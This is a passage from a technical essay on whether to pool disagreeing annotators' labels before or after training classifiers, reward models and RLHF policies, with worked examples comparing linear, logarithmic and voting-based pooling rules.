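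With a restricted model, pooling before training can give a different result from pooling after it, even if every annotator labels every post. Suppose posts vary in severity from 0 to 10, and one annotator calls everything above 3 toxic, while the other calls everything above 7 toxic. Their average label is 0 up to 3, 0.5 between 3 and 7, and 1 above 7. A logistic regression on severity can fit either annotator's labels almost exactly, so training one for each annotator and averaging the predictions can closely match all three levels. A single regression trained on the averaged labels can only fit one smooth slope through them.

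Majority voting can have an advantage when the assumed curve doesn't match the annotators' behaviour. Cheng and colleagues find that, in this situation, extra labels per item eventually stop improving a classifier trained on all the labels. But a classifier trained on majority votes keeps getting better at separating the two classes, though its probabilities remain too extreme.

Pooling after training has a further disadvantage when data is scarce, because each annotator's model learns from only a fraction of the labels. In one dataset of Nigerian Pidgin posts studied in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), one of eleven annotators supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676. A model of the second annotator may be poor, but an equal-weight pool would give it as much influence as the model of the first.

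### Early experiments with joint training and separate heads

In *Learning from Imperfect Annotations* (2020), Platanios, Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested whether developers should merge annotators' labels before training a classifier. Their method adds a classifier to the Dawid–Skene model of annotator errors, so that the classifier's predictions help estimate the true labels. A two-stage pipeline, which merges the labels before training, can't use those predictions to correct the merged labels.

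On photos of two species of bird, with 39 labels per photo, the joint method recovered 93.0% of the true labels. Taking majority votes and then training a classifier recovered 78.4%, and replacing the majority vote with a method that estimates annotators' competence recovered 78.8%. But without visual features of the photos, the joint method recovered only 78.9%. Merging the two stages therefore made little difference unless the classifier could use a bird's appearance to identify wrong votes. On pairs of sentences with ten labels each, the joint method recovered 93.1%, while a competence-weighted vote with no classifier recovered 92.7%.

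Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared majority voting with several ways of modelling annotators separately. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of hateful posts that a classifier flags with the share of flagged posts that are hateful. A classifier trained on majority votes scored 57.3 out of 100. Eighteen separate models, one per annotator, scored 53.5 when pooled by majority vote after training. A shared network with 18 heads, one per annotator, scored 59.5.

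The last two methods both pool after training, so the order of pooling can't explain the six-point gap between them, which is larger than the gap between either method and majority voting. The main difference is that the shared network is trained on everyone's labels, while each separate model is trained on only one person's. The order may explain some of the shared network's two-point gain over majority voting, but that comparison also changes whose votes count, because the network's heads represent all 18 annotators and the test label comes from the three or so who saw the post.

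The advantage was also inconsistent on a second dataset, of comments labelled for six emotions. With all 82 annotators, the heads scored higher than majority voting on two emotions. With only the 53 annotators who each gave more than 1,000 labels, they did so on four, though the ranges of scores largely overlapped.

### Large gaps from classifiers that barely learned

Some recent comparisons report much larger differences. *Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) trained two language models on four datasets, using majority votes, separate annotator models or soft labels. On the Gab posts, the larger RoBERTa model's macro-F1 was 48.6 with majority votes, 47.8 with separate models and 72.3 with soft labels. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for "hate" and "not hate".

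Accuracy was nearly identical, at 91.5%, 91.5% and 91.7%. About 91% of the posts are not hateful. If that share were 91.5% in the test set, a classifier that always answered "not hate" would have an accuracy of 91.5% and a macro-F1 of 47.8. The separate models match both figures, so they probably never detected hate, and the majority-vote model hardly did better. Training on majority votes doesn't always cause this failure, since Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a working hate detector on majority votes from the same corpus. Elsewhere the ranking sometimes reversed. On abusive messages to chatbots, RoBERTa scored 61.2 with majority votes and 49.0 with soft labels.

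Belay and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 40 datasets in 18 languages. They grouped annotators who tended to agree, merged the labels within each group before training, and pooled the groups' predictions afterwards. This compromise between the two orders gives each model more data than a single annotator could supply. On the Nigerian Pidgin posts, which annotators labelled as positive, negative or neutral, majority voting had a macro-F1 of 23.5, an ensemble of individual annotators' models had 24.0, and a network with one output per group had 71.8.

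Again, the lowest scores are close to what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. Annotators labelled about 55% of the Pidgin posts negative, so always answering "negative" would score about 24. On posts in Mozambican Portuguese, 66% of which were neutral, majority voting scored 26.5, exactly what always answering "neutral" would score. Pooling after training didn't prevent this either. On hate speech in Igbo, a network with one output per annotator scored 27.0, which matches the score for always answering "abuse".

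A fairer test of grouping compares two ensembles that both pool predictions after training. Belay and colleagues formed groups on 15 datasets, and the ensemble of group models beat the ensemble of individual models on 11 of them. They attribute much of the gain to each group model having more training data. Pooling later leaves each model with less data, but a shared network can reduce this problem without merging anyone's labels.

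### Comparisons that change less

Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on fixed numerical representations of texts and images from existing models, using either majority votes or soft labels as the training target. They changed little else, though they tuned the training settings separately for each kind of label. On three datasets, soft labels reduced the KL divergence from the annotators' distribution by 32% on average. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and stayed about the same on politeness and image classification. Taking the majority vote before training explains most of the difference in KL divergence, because it removes the distribution that the classifier is supposed to match.

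Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiments separate the loss of information from the effects of training noise. They used 10,000 images with roughly 50 votes each, and measured log loss against the full distribution of votes. Majority voting had a loss of 0.728, soft labels 0.510 and randomly drawn raw labels 0.505. The last two are statistically indistinguishable, as expected from the proof. With only five votes per image, raw labels did slightly better than soft labels, at 0.560 against 0.586. Both methods used the same votes and had the same expected loss, so the order of pooling can't account for this gap. The noise from drawing labels may have kept the model from overfitting to the five votes, but with only five runs per method, the gap is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

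How often the developer redraws the labels matters more. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each drawn label for 50 passes through the data instead of redrawing it on each pass, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. A developer who draws one annotation per item and discards the rest should therefore not expect the same result as averaging, at least with a dataset of this size.

Two other comparisons find that soft labels can improve the decisions themselves. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the benefit of correcting an old label from that of keeping the new votes as a distribution. On ambiguous images, training on the distribution gave accuracy 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points higher than training on the new majority label. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments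 with unstated premises, the share of implicit arguments that a classifier found rose from 0.608 to 0.706 with soft labels. The training objective also changed, so the paper doesn't attribute the whole gain to preserving disagreement.

### Contested items

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared three pipelines on posts that annotators had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) did the same for sexism in 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments. Both compared predictions with majority labels and found little overall difference between the pipelines. The Arabic figures are for MARBERT, one of the two models that Bazaid and Zubiaga trained.

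| Dataset and measure | Majority vote | Soft labels | One head per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or offensive posts, accuracy | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Sexist comments, macro-F1 | 75.9 | 77.3 | 77.0 |

The pipelines differed more in confidence. When Muhumuza and colleagues' classifiers mislabeled a post that annotators had split between "hateful" and "offensive", their average confidence was 0.71 after training on majority votes, 0.65 with soft labels and 0.50 with the average of 106 heads. Averaging people with different thresholds should produce some of the drop from 0.65 to 0.50. But some heads had as few as 50 training posts, so the lack of data may also have made them uncertain.

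All three classifiers were much less accurate on contested posts than on unanimous ones, by 22 points with majority votes and 28 with heads. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the remedy must be better annotation, because no training method closed the gap. But even a perfect model of the annotators would be less accurate on contested posts. If each of three annotators independently calls a post hateful with probability 0.6 and offensive otherwise, the majority label is "hateful" only 65% of the time, so no classifier can predict that label correctly more often than that.

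Bazaid and Zubiaga's study comes closest to isolating the effect of pooling order. The same three annotators labelled every comment in a given dialect, so differences in who labelled which comments could not affect the result. All three pipelines also used the same underlying model and data split. The main remaining difference is that the researchers used a different measure for each pipeline to decide when to stop training.

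The average absolute gap between the predicted and actual share of annotators who called a comment sexist was 0.26 with majority votes, 0.24 with soft labels and 0.22 with heads. The heads' small advantage may arise because they output whole votes, while the soft-label model outputs a probability, and whole votes can produce a smaller average absolute gap. If a comment has a 60% chance of getting no "sexist" votes and a 40% chance of getting all three, predicting a share of 0 gives an expected gap of 0.40, but predicting the mean share of 0.4 gives 0.48.

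Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. None of the pipelines reliably identified which comments were contested. If a model can't distinguish the two kinds, averaging the labels before training can make its predictions less certain even on comments where all three annotators agreed.

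## Pooling before or after learning a reward and a policy

A reward model is a classifier too, because it predicts which of two responses an annotator will choose. But the developer then uses its scores to train a policy, so the annotators' views pass through two rounds of learning. The developer can merge the annotators' votes before the first round, their rewards between the two rounds, or their policies after the second.

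### One pair of responses

Suppose three annotators prefer response A to response B with probabilities of 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2, and each casts the same number of votes. If the developer pools all the votes in one dataset, A wins 46% of them. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives A a reward 0.15 below B's, so B ranks higher. If the developer instead fits a separate model for each annotator, the reward gaps in favour of A are 4.60, −1.39 and −1.39. Averaging them gives 0.61, which corresponds to a probability of 0.65, so A ranks higher.

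Pooling the votes gives the linear pool and averaging the reward gaps gives the logarithmic pool, so the two respond differently to a shared update. Suppose everyone learns something that multiplies their odds of choosing A by 4. The annotators' probabilities of choosing A become 0.997, 0.5 and 0.5, and A wins 67% of their new votes. Adding the update to the reward learned from their old pooled votes gives A 78% instead. Averaging the reward gaps gives A 88%, whether the update comes before or after the averaging.

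As in any logarithmic pool, one extreme report can decide the result. If the first annotator's 0.99 were 0.9, the average would give 0.45 and B would rank higher. Extreme probabilities are also hard to estimate from votes, since telling 0.99 from 0.999 takes hundreds of votes from one person. If the annotator happened to choose A every time, no finite reward gap would fit best, and the developer's penalty on large rewards would determine the average.

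*PEBS* (2026) studies annotators who use a 0–100 scale in different ways. It objects that a pooled reward model fits an average annotator who matches no real one. That is true of the 0.46 here, but it is also true of the 0.65.

### What a pooled fit maximises

With more than two responses, whether a pooled fit ranks A above B can depend on the other responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's votes ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another response drawn at random. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give any response any reward.

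The proof needs one derivative. Raising the reward of a response improves the fit at a rate proportional to

(its recorded win rate) − (its predicted win rate),

where both rates are averages over the other responses. At the best fit, this difference is zero for every response. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards and the recorded win rates put the responses in the same order. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work preceded Bradley and Terry's.

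Suppose the three annotators also judge a third response, C. The first places it between A and B, while the other two think it is much worse than both.

| | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Second and third annotators, each | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| Pooled votes | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

A's average win rate is 0.71 and B's is 0.61, so the pooled fit now ranks A above B. Nobody has changed their mind about the two, and B still wins 54% of the votes between them. The average of three separately fitted rewards is 0.61 higher for A than for B, with or without C. Averaging the rewards has the locality property that the uniqueness theorem for logarithmic pools assumes, which the pooled fit lacks.

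This dependence matters because a language model often produces many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding near-duplicate candidates can change the rewards that a pooled fit gives to other responses. If the developer samples ten versions of C, comparisons with C will mostly determine the win rates of A and B, even though the annotators have expressed no new opinion about A or B.

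If we first take a majority vote on each pair, we get another rule, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule. It ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the table, two of the three annotators prefer B to A and B to C, so B comes first.

### Strong preferences and frequent votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate a drawback of the Borda count with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' votes therefore leads the chatbot to leave it out. If including the information took one unit of benefit from each of 80% of users and gave each of the others ten, the average benefit would rise by 1.2 units, but four votes in five would go against it.

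They prove that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from anonymous comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. The pooled fit recovers the right order when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, with no unusual gaps in that distribution. The Pell Grant example violates that condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about other advice.

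Fitting one reward per annotator solves this only if people choose more consistently when they feel more strongly, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In the theorem, everyone always chooses the response they like better, so a student who needs the grant and one who mildly prefers reading about it cast identical votes, and separate rewards don't measure how strongly each of them feels.

The same paper measured the effect of pooling votes that follow different criteria. In one public dataset, annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on harmlessness alone and 52.4% for one trained on helpfulness alone.

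As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a range of possible rewards for each response, then score the response by the bottom of that range. One version scored the harmful answer higher only 13.4% of the time, and it judged helpfulness with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary pooled model. Pooled votes therefore retain some information about disagreement, but not about who disagreed.

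### Votes that no single reward can fit

Each annotator in the table has a consistent set of rewards, but no single reward function fits their pooled votes. In those votes, A beats C by a log-odds of 3.18 and B beats C by 0.81, so a reward function that matched both would put A ahead of B by 2.36. But A trails B by 0.15 in the votes. Averaging rewards never creates this conflict, because an average of reward functions is also a reward function.

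*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies an extreme case in which pooled preferences form a cycle. Annotators choose response A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3. Any single reward function must mispredict at least one of these preferences. Three people with firm rankings can produce such a cycle if their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB.

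The paper also finds that a more capable reward model can make the conflict worse. A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then scores the embedding. Dong and colleagues split the model's avoidable loss into a part from embeddings that fail to distinguish different responses and a part from preferences that no single score can fit. Under mild conditions, their lower bound on the first part falls as the embedding becomes more detailed, while their bound on the second rises because the model can tell apart responses that form cycles. On synthetic data and three real datasets, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

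### A family of pooling rules

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, consider annotators who report a probability for each candidate response instead of voting. They pool the reports with a family of rules, one for each value of a number α:

T(y) = c × (P₁(y)^α + … + Pₙ(y)^α)^(1/α).

Setting α to 1 gives the equal-weight linear pool, and letting α approach 0 gives the logarithmic, or geometric, pool. Very negative values of α give the lowest report for each response, and very large values give the highest. Park and colleagues remark that the geometric pool satisfies external Bayesianity.

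They pair this with a family of rules for rewards:

R(y) = (1/α) × log [(exp(α r₁(y)) + … + exp(α rₙ(y))) / n].

When α is 0, R is the plain average. They prove that the two families match for every α, so a developer who pools the annotators' probabilities should get the same preferences as one who pools their rewards. The theorem assumes a common lower bound on the annotators' rewards and the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists by making P(y) proportional to exp(r(y)).

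The normalising constants decide whether this is true. Write Pᵢ(y) = exp(rᵢ(y))/Zᵢ, where Zᵢ makes annotator i's probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the reward rule shows that exp(R(y)) is proportional to

(Z₁^α × P₁(y)^α + … + Zₙ^α × Pₙ(y)^α)^(1/α).

In the geometric case, the constants combine into one factor that is the same for every response, so they cancel. For any other α, they stay inside the sum and act as weights on the annotators. The proof treats the constants as equal because the rewards share a bound, but they can differ even when the bound is the same.

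A small example shows the gap. Suppose one annotator gives three responses rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 1, 1 and 0, so both sets run from 0 to 1. With α at 1, pooling the probabilities gives the first response 0.499, while pooling the rewards gives it 0.487. The theorem therefore holds as stated for the logarithmic pool, but for the other rules only in special cases, such as when the constants are equal. A developer could make them equal by subtracting log Zᵢ from each annotator's rewards, but would have to repeat this whenever the list of candidates changed.

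The constants also explain which rules commute. If everyone's reward for y rises by the same amount, R(y) rises by that amount too, whatever α is. So every rule in the reward family commutes with a shared update, while in the probability family only the logarithmic pool does. With α at 1, the reward rule is a linear pool with weights proportional to Zᵢ, and the update multiplies each Zᵢ by the probability annotator i assigned to the evidence. The same reweighting made the linear pool commute when Evans and Guo derived it from Bayes' rule. The probability family loses these weights because it rescales each annotator's probabilities to sum to one before pooling.

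However, comparisons can't supply them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, note that a Bradley–Terry model predicts the same votes if the developer adds a constant to every reward for a prompt. In the example, adding 2 to all of the first annotator's rewards leaves that person's preferences unchanged but moves the pooled probability of the first response from 0.487 to 0.552. Averaging is the only rule in the reward family that such constants don't affect.

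The choice of α also determines how much an annotator can gain by exaggerating. Park and colleagues consider one annotator who assigns a response a probability of 0.6 while all the others assign it 0.2. The rule that takes the lowest report for each response yields 1/3, but the first annotator can raise this to 0.6 by reporting 0.87. With ten annotators and a logarithmic pool, the first annotator would have to report a probability within about one in 15 million of certainty to get the same result, and with a linear pool no report would be enough. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for the effect of their reports on everyone else, which would remove the incentive to exaggerate, though labelling projects are not usually run this way.

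### From rewards to policies

In the last stage, the developer trains a policy π to maximise

(average reward) − β × KL(π, ref),

where ref is the reference policy, KL measures how far π has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. If the policy can take any form, the best one for annotator i's reward is

πᵢ(y) = ref(y) × exp(rᵢ(y)/β) / Zᵢ,

with Zᵢ now making these probabilities sum to one. To check this, solve the formula for rᵢ(y) and substitute it into the objective. What remains is a constant minus β × KL(π, πᵢ), which is largest when π equals πᵢ.

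Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the trained policy as the posterior. Wang and colleagues give a case in which this is literally true. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that people would judge a response good, and β is 1, the trained policy is the reference policy conditioned on the response being good.

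Now pool the annotators' policies logarithmically, with weights w₁ to wₙ:

π₁(y)^w₁ × … × πₙ(y)^wₙ = ref(y)^(w₁ + … + wₙ) × exp((w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y))/β) / constant.

If the weights sum to one, the right-hand side is the policy for the weighted average of the rewards. The developer therefore gets the same policy by averaging the rewards and training one policy as by training a policy for each annotator and pooling them. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to combine trained models without retraining. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also trains a policy for each reward and combines them afterwards.

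The weights must sum to one so that the pool counts the reference once. Suppose β is 1 and the reference gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8. If the three annotators' policies give A probabilities of 0.96, 0.06 and 0.06, their equal-weight logarithmic pool gives A 0.31, as does a policy trained on the average reward. The multiplicative pool gives A 0.09, because it counts the reference's higher probability for B three times.

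A developer may want the sum of the rewards instead of their average. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) derives a correction for weights with any total, which multiplies the weighted product of the policies by the reference policy raised to the power of one minus that total. With three weights of one, this divides the product by the square of the reference policy and raises A's probability to 0.61. The same correction removes extra copies of a common prior when annotators hold private evidence.

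Annotators need not share a reference policy. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that a weighted sum of penalties for diverging from several references equals, up to a constant, a single penalty for diverging from their logarithmic pool. The same algebra gives another reason to pool policies logarithmically. Each annotator's objective is a constant minus β × KL(π, πᵢ), so the policy that maximises the weighted average of their objectives is the logarithmic pool of their policies.

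### A shared update to a policy

In this setting, a common update changes every annotator's reward for a response y by the same amount, s(y). The amount can differ between responses but not between annotators. For example, everyone might discover that one response contains an error and mark it down equally. If some care about the error more than others, they have no common likelihood, even though they learned the same thing. (Whether such a change counts as learning depends on whether the rewards express beliefs at all.)

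Each annotator's policy gains a factor of exp(s(y)/β), and so does their logarithmic pool. The developer therefore gets the same policy either by retraining each annotator's policy on the new rewards and pooling again, or by taking the old pool as the reference and training it on s alone with the same β. If the policies use different values of β, the pool gives more influence to the rewards of annotators whose policies were trained with a weaker penalty.

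Mixing policies linearly breaks the identity. If the reference stays at 0.2 and the shared update multiplies A's odds by 4, the annotators' policies move to 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2.

| How the developer combines the policies | Pool-then-update | Update-then-pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The linear mixture also does not represent any fixed compromise between the rewards. It raises A's probability from a reference of 0.2 to 0.36 but lowers it from a reference of 0.5 to 0.46, though the annotators' rewards are identical in both cases. The logarithmic pool multiplies the reference odds of A by 1.84 in both.

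The methods differ more when β is smaller. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can turn a minor error in pooling rewards into a large shift in the policy. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, a policy trained on the pooled votes gives A a probability of 0.19, one trained on the average reward gives it more than 0.99, and the linear mixture of three policies gives it 0.33.

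*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) compares linear pooling to choosing a dictator at random. Each time the chatbot responds, the developer in effect picks one annotator at random and follows that person's policy. The logarithmic pool favours compromise instead. Suppose one annotator's policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and another's gives them 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. The linear mixture gives the middle response 0.09, and the logarithmic pool gives it 0.32.

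A developer may still want a lottery. If two groups of users like different styles of joke, alternating between the styles may please both groups more than telling jokes that neither finds very funny. But the developer should not describe this mixture as the optimum for the groups' average reward.

### Whole responses and single tokens

The identity applies to probabilities of complete responses. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nobody can list every possible response to rescale their probabilities. Shi and colleagues therefore combine the models' predictions for each next token. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) do the same in *PoEM* and note that the result generally differs from pooling complete responses.

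This difference is another case of the problem of merging categories. Suppose there are three possible responses. One begins with "No", and the other two begin with "Yes" and continue in either a rude or a dangerous way. One annotator's policy gives these responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and another's gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Both policies begin with "No" 40% of the time, so pooling token by token also gives "No" a probability of 0.40. Pooling complete responses gives it 0.47, the same result as when these figures were annotators' beliefs about "fine", "rude" and "dangerous".

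Pooling token by token also makes the order matter. Suppose a shared penalty divides the weight of the dangerous response by 8. If the developer pools token by token and then applies the penalty to complete responses, "No" gets 0.54. If the developer applies the penalty to each annotator's policy before pooling, "No" gets 0.58. Pooling complete responses gives 0.61 in both orders. The penalty affects the first token differently for each annotator because they expect "Yes" to lead to different endings.

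### How trained policies compare

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the identity by pooling policies and comparing the result with a policy trained on the combined reward. Most of their experiments used a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The rewards measured properties such as correctness, readability and length, or came from existing reward models, so the tests concern the mathematics of pooling rather than disagreement between particular people.

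For mathematics problems, one policy was trained to be correct and another to control the length of its answers. The pooled policy came within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy of a policy trained on both goals, and within 15 tokens of its average answer length. The better single policy could be off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. When the combined rewards came from reward models, the pooled policies increased reward by 78% to 108% as much as direct training did.

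Two policies can earn the same reward while behaving differently, so Hamidieh and colleagues also measured the pooled policy's KL divergence from the directly trained policy. When the models had learned from their own current responses, the pooled policy was closer to the trained one than the reference was for all 43 combined rewards. When the models had learned from a fixed set of comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, the pooled policy was closer for only 13 of 32, even though it could match the trained policy's reward.

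Two of their training recipes discard the scale of the reward. A policy trained on a combined reward then moves about as far from the reference as one trained on a single reward, while an average of several policies stays closer to the reference because their changes partly cancel. To correct this, the researchers multiply the pooled change by a factor γ:

pooled log-probability = log ref + γ × (average log-probability − log ref) + constant.

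This let pooling recover more of the reward gain, between 83% and 100%. It is also a form of extremising that starts from the reference, so for the pool to count a shared update exactly once, the developer has to build that update into the reference and retrain each policy from there.

Shi and colleagues compared their method with merging the models' internal parameters, which takes less computation and is neither linear nor logarithmic pooling of the policies. With three equally weighted goals, pooling predictions earned 12.8% more reward overall than merging parameters. Compared with full retraining on the combined reward, pooling generally did better at summarising Reddit posts but worse at balancing harmlessness with humour. If optimisation were exact, retraining and pooling complete responses would perform equally well, so part of the difference must come from imperfect training or from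 combining predictions one token at a time.

Training a reward or a policy for each annotator also requires enough data from each. Park and colleagues used the five most active annotators in a dataset of summaries, with 5,373 comparisons each. On the larger of two language models, a shared reward model with one head per annotator predicted individual choices significantly better than a single pooled model. Few annotators supply thousands of comparisons, but *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that needs very few from a newcomer. It first learns a small set of basic reward functions from everybody, and can then represent the newcomer by a few weights fitted to their comparisons.

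Hamidieh and colleagues do something similar with policies. They score a small sample of responses with a new reward, then approximate the policy for that reward as a weighted product of existing policies. A check on the sample indicates how well the existing policies cover the new reward. Of the 23 predictions that passed the check, three neither recovered half of the reward gain nor came closer to the trained policy than the reference policy did. Of the other 27, 15 failed on both counts. A developer could try this with a new annotator's reward, but would need the check, because combining existing policies can't satisfy a wish that none of them reflects.

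### The scale of a reward

Averaging rewards assumes that one unit of reward means the same for every annotator. If the developer halved the first annotator's reward gap in the original example, the average would fall from 0.65 to 0.46 and B would rank higher. The developer needs a reason to choose one scale over the other.

The Bradley–Terry model sets the scale by how consistently a person chooses, which may reflect attention as well as strength of feeling. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a version that gives each annotator a separate slope:

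log-odds that annotator i prefers A to B = γᵢ × (score of A − score of B).

Here γᵢ measures reliability, so a careless annotator has a slope near zero. The model can estimate the slopes because it uses the same underlying scores for everyone. If tastes also differ, strong feelings and careful clicking produce the same votes. The first annotator's 0.99 could mean that this person feels strongly about A, or only that the other two were tired and clicked less carefully.

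Even with a common scale, averaging lets one person's enthusiasm outweigh another's objection. Wang and colleagues make this point about separate goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose one response beats an acceptable reference response with probability 0.9 on each goal, while another does so with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Summing their reward gaps over the reference gives both responses the same total. Wang and colleagues instead add the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgements are independent, the product is the chance that a response is good on both goals: 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second.

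With B as the reference response, this method gives A a score of 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.04 across the three annotators and B a score of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so B ranks higher. The method commutes with an update that adds the same amount to everyone's transformed score, but not with one that adds the same amount to everyone's original reward, because the transformation shrinks gains for people who already like the response.

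### Combining policies without comparing scales

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid the question of scale by using only each person's ranking of policies. There are infinitely many possible policies, so they define a policy's rank as the fraction of all policies, by volume, that the person likes less. Doubling someone's rewards leaves this fraction unchanged. They then adapt several voting rules to these ranks.

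With only A and B, a policy is a probability p of giving A. The first annotator prefers higher values of p, and the other two prefer lower ones. The Borda count adds up the three ranks, p + (1−p) + (1−p), which is largest when p is 0, so the chatbot always gives B.

Another of their rules, the proportional veto core, lets any fraction of the annotators reject the same fraction of policies. The first annotator can reject the third of policies with the lowest p, and the other two can together reject the two thirds with the highest p, which leaves p at 1/3. Nash bargaining, which Park and colleagues describe as an alternative to averaging, also doesn't depend on scale. It picks the policy that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over their worst outcome. Here that product is p × (1−p)², which is largest at p = 1/3.

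The table compares these rules with rules that use reward sizes, assuming an even reference and β = 1. The last column shows the results after doubling the first annotator's rewards.

| Method | Probability of A | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One reward fitted to pooled votes | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Linear mixture of policies | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Average reward, or logarithmic pool of policies | 0.65 | 0.89 |
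| Borda count over policies | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional veto core | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Alamdari and colleagues also adapt approval voting and a fairness rule based on quantiles. In their experiments, the quantile rule appeared especially fair. Some of the voting rules are hard to compute, and they tested the rules on decision problems much smaller than writing text. For writing text, a developer could not directly measure the volume of all possible policies.

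Ignoring scale also prevents a rule from commuting with every shared update, provided the rule gives both responses some probability. Suppose all three annotators have a reward gap of 1 in favour of A, and everyone's rewards are doubled. A rule that ignores scale must leave the policy unchanged. But doubling a gap of 1 is the same as adding 1 to it, and a rule that commutes with shared updates must pass that addition on to the policy.

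The veto core shows the conflict in the original example. If a shared update multiplies everyone's odds of choosing A by 8, all three annotators prefer A, and the rule chooses a policy that gives A with probability 1. Applying the same update to the old policy, which gave A with probability 1/3, raises that probability to only 0.80. A developer who uses such a rule must keep every annotator's rewards and rerun the vote after each update, because the pooled policy does not record how close annotators were to changing their minds.

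## Labels that mix beliefs with values

An annotator may change which response they prefer because they learned a fact or because they now want something different from the chatbot. Bayes' rule covers only the first kind of change. So whether external Bayesianity makes sense for a label that means "better" rather than "true" depends on whether the annotator was expressing a belief or a value.

### What a label is for

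*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for the people who compare a chatbot's responses. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can exercise authority, deciding as representatives of the public how the chatbot should behave.

When OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, they used annotators to stand in for themselves. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators for agreement with the researchers' own labels, with a soft threshold of 75%. In such a pipeline, an annotator's 0.8 amounts to a credence that the designers would prefer the response. There is one correct answer, so it is sensible to require that pooling commute with updating. If the designers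 publish a ruling on a similar case, the annotators can agree on how strongly it bears on this one. But if the designers change their policy, the old labels are only estimates of what they would have preferred under the old policy. No likelihood ratio will convert those into estimates of what they would prefer under the new one, so the designers need new labels.

When annotators supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, the demand that pooling commute with updating applies as it did to the two medicines. Coyne thinks a yes/no target is usually enough for facts, since a majority of fairly reliable people is probably right. A developer who expects more evidence should still keep the probability. In the earlier example of five votes, the logarithmic pool was 0.9 for a unanimous vote and 0.61 for a three-to-two vote. An unfavourable study with a likelihood ratio of 1/4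 would lower these to 0.69 and 0.28, so it should reverse only the divided verdict.

An annotator asked whether most people would find a joke offensive can update that estimate after seeing an opinion poll. But an annotator who reports being offended is one data point in a poll, and the share of such reports does not follow Bayes' rule. If the public learns something that changes its view of the joke, the developer has to ask people again.

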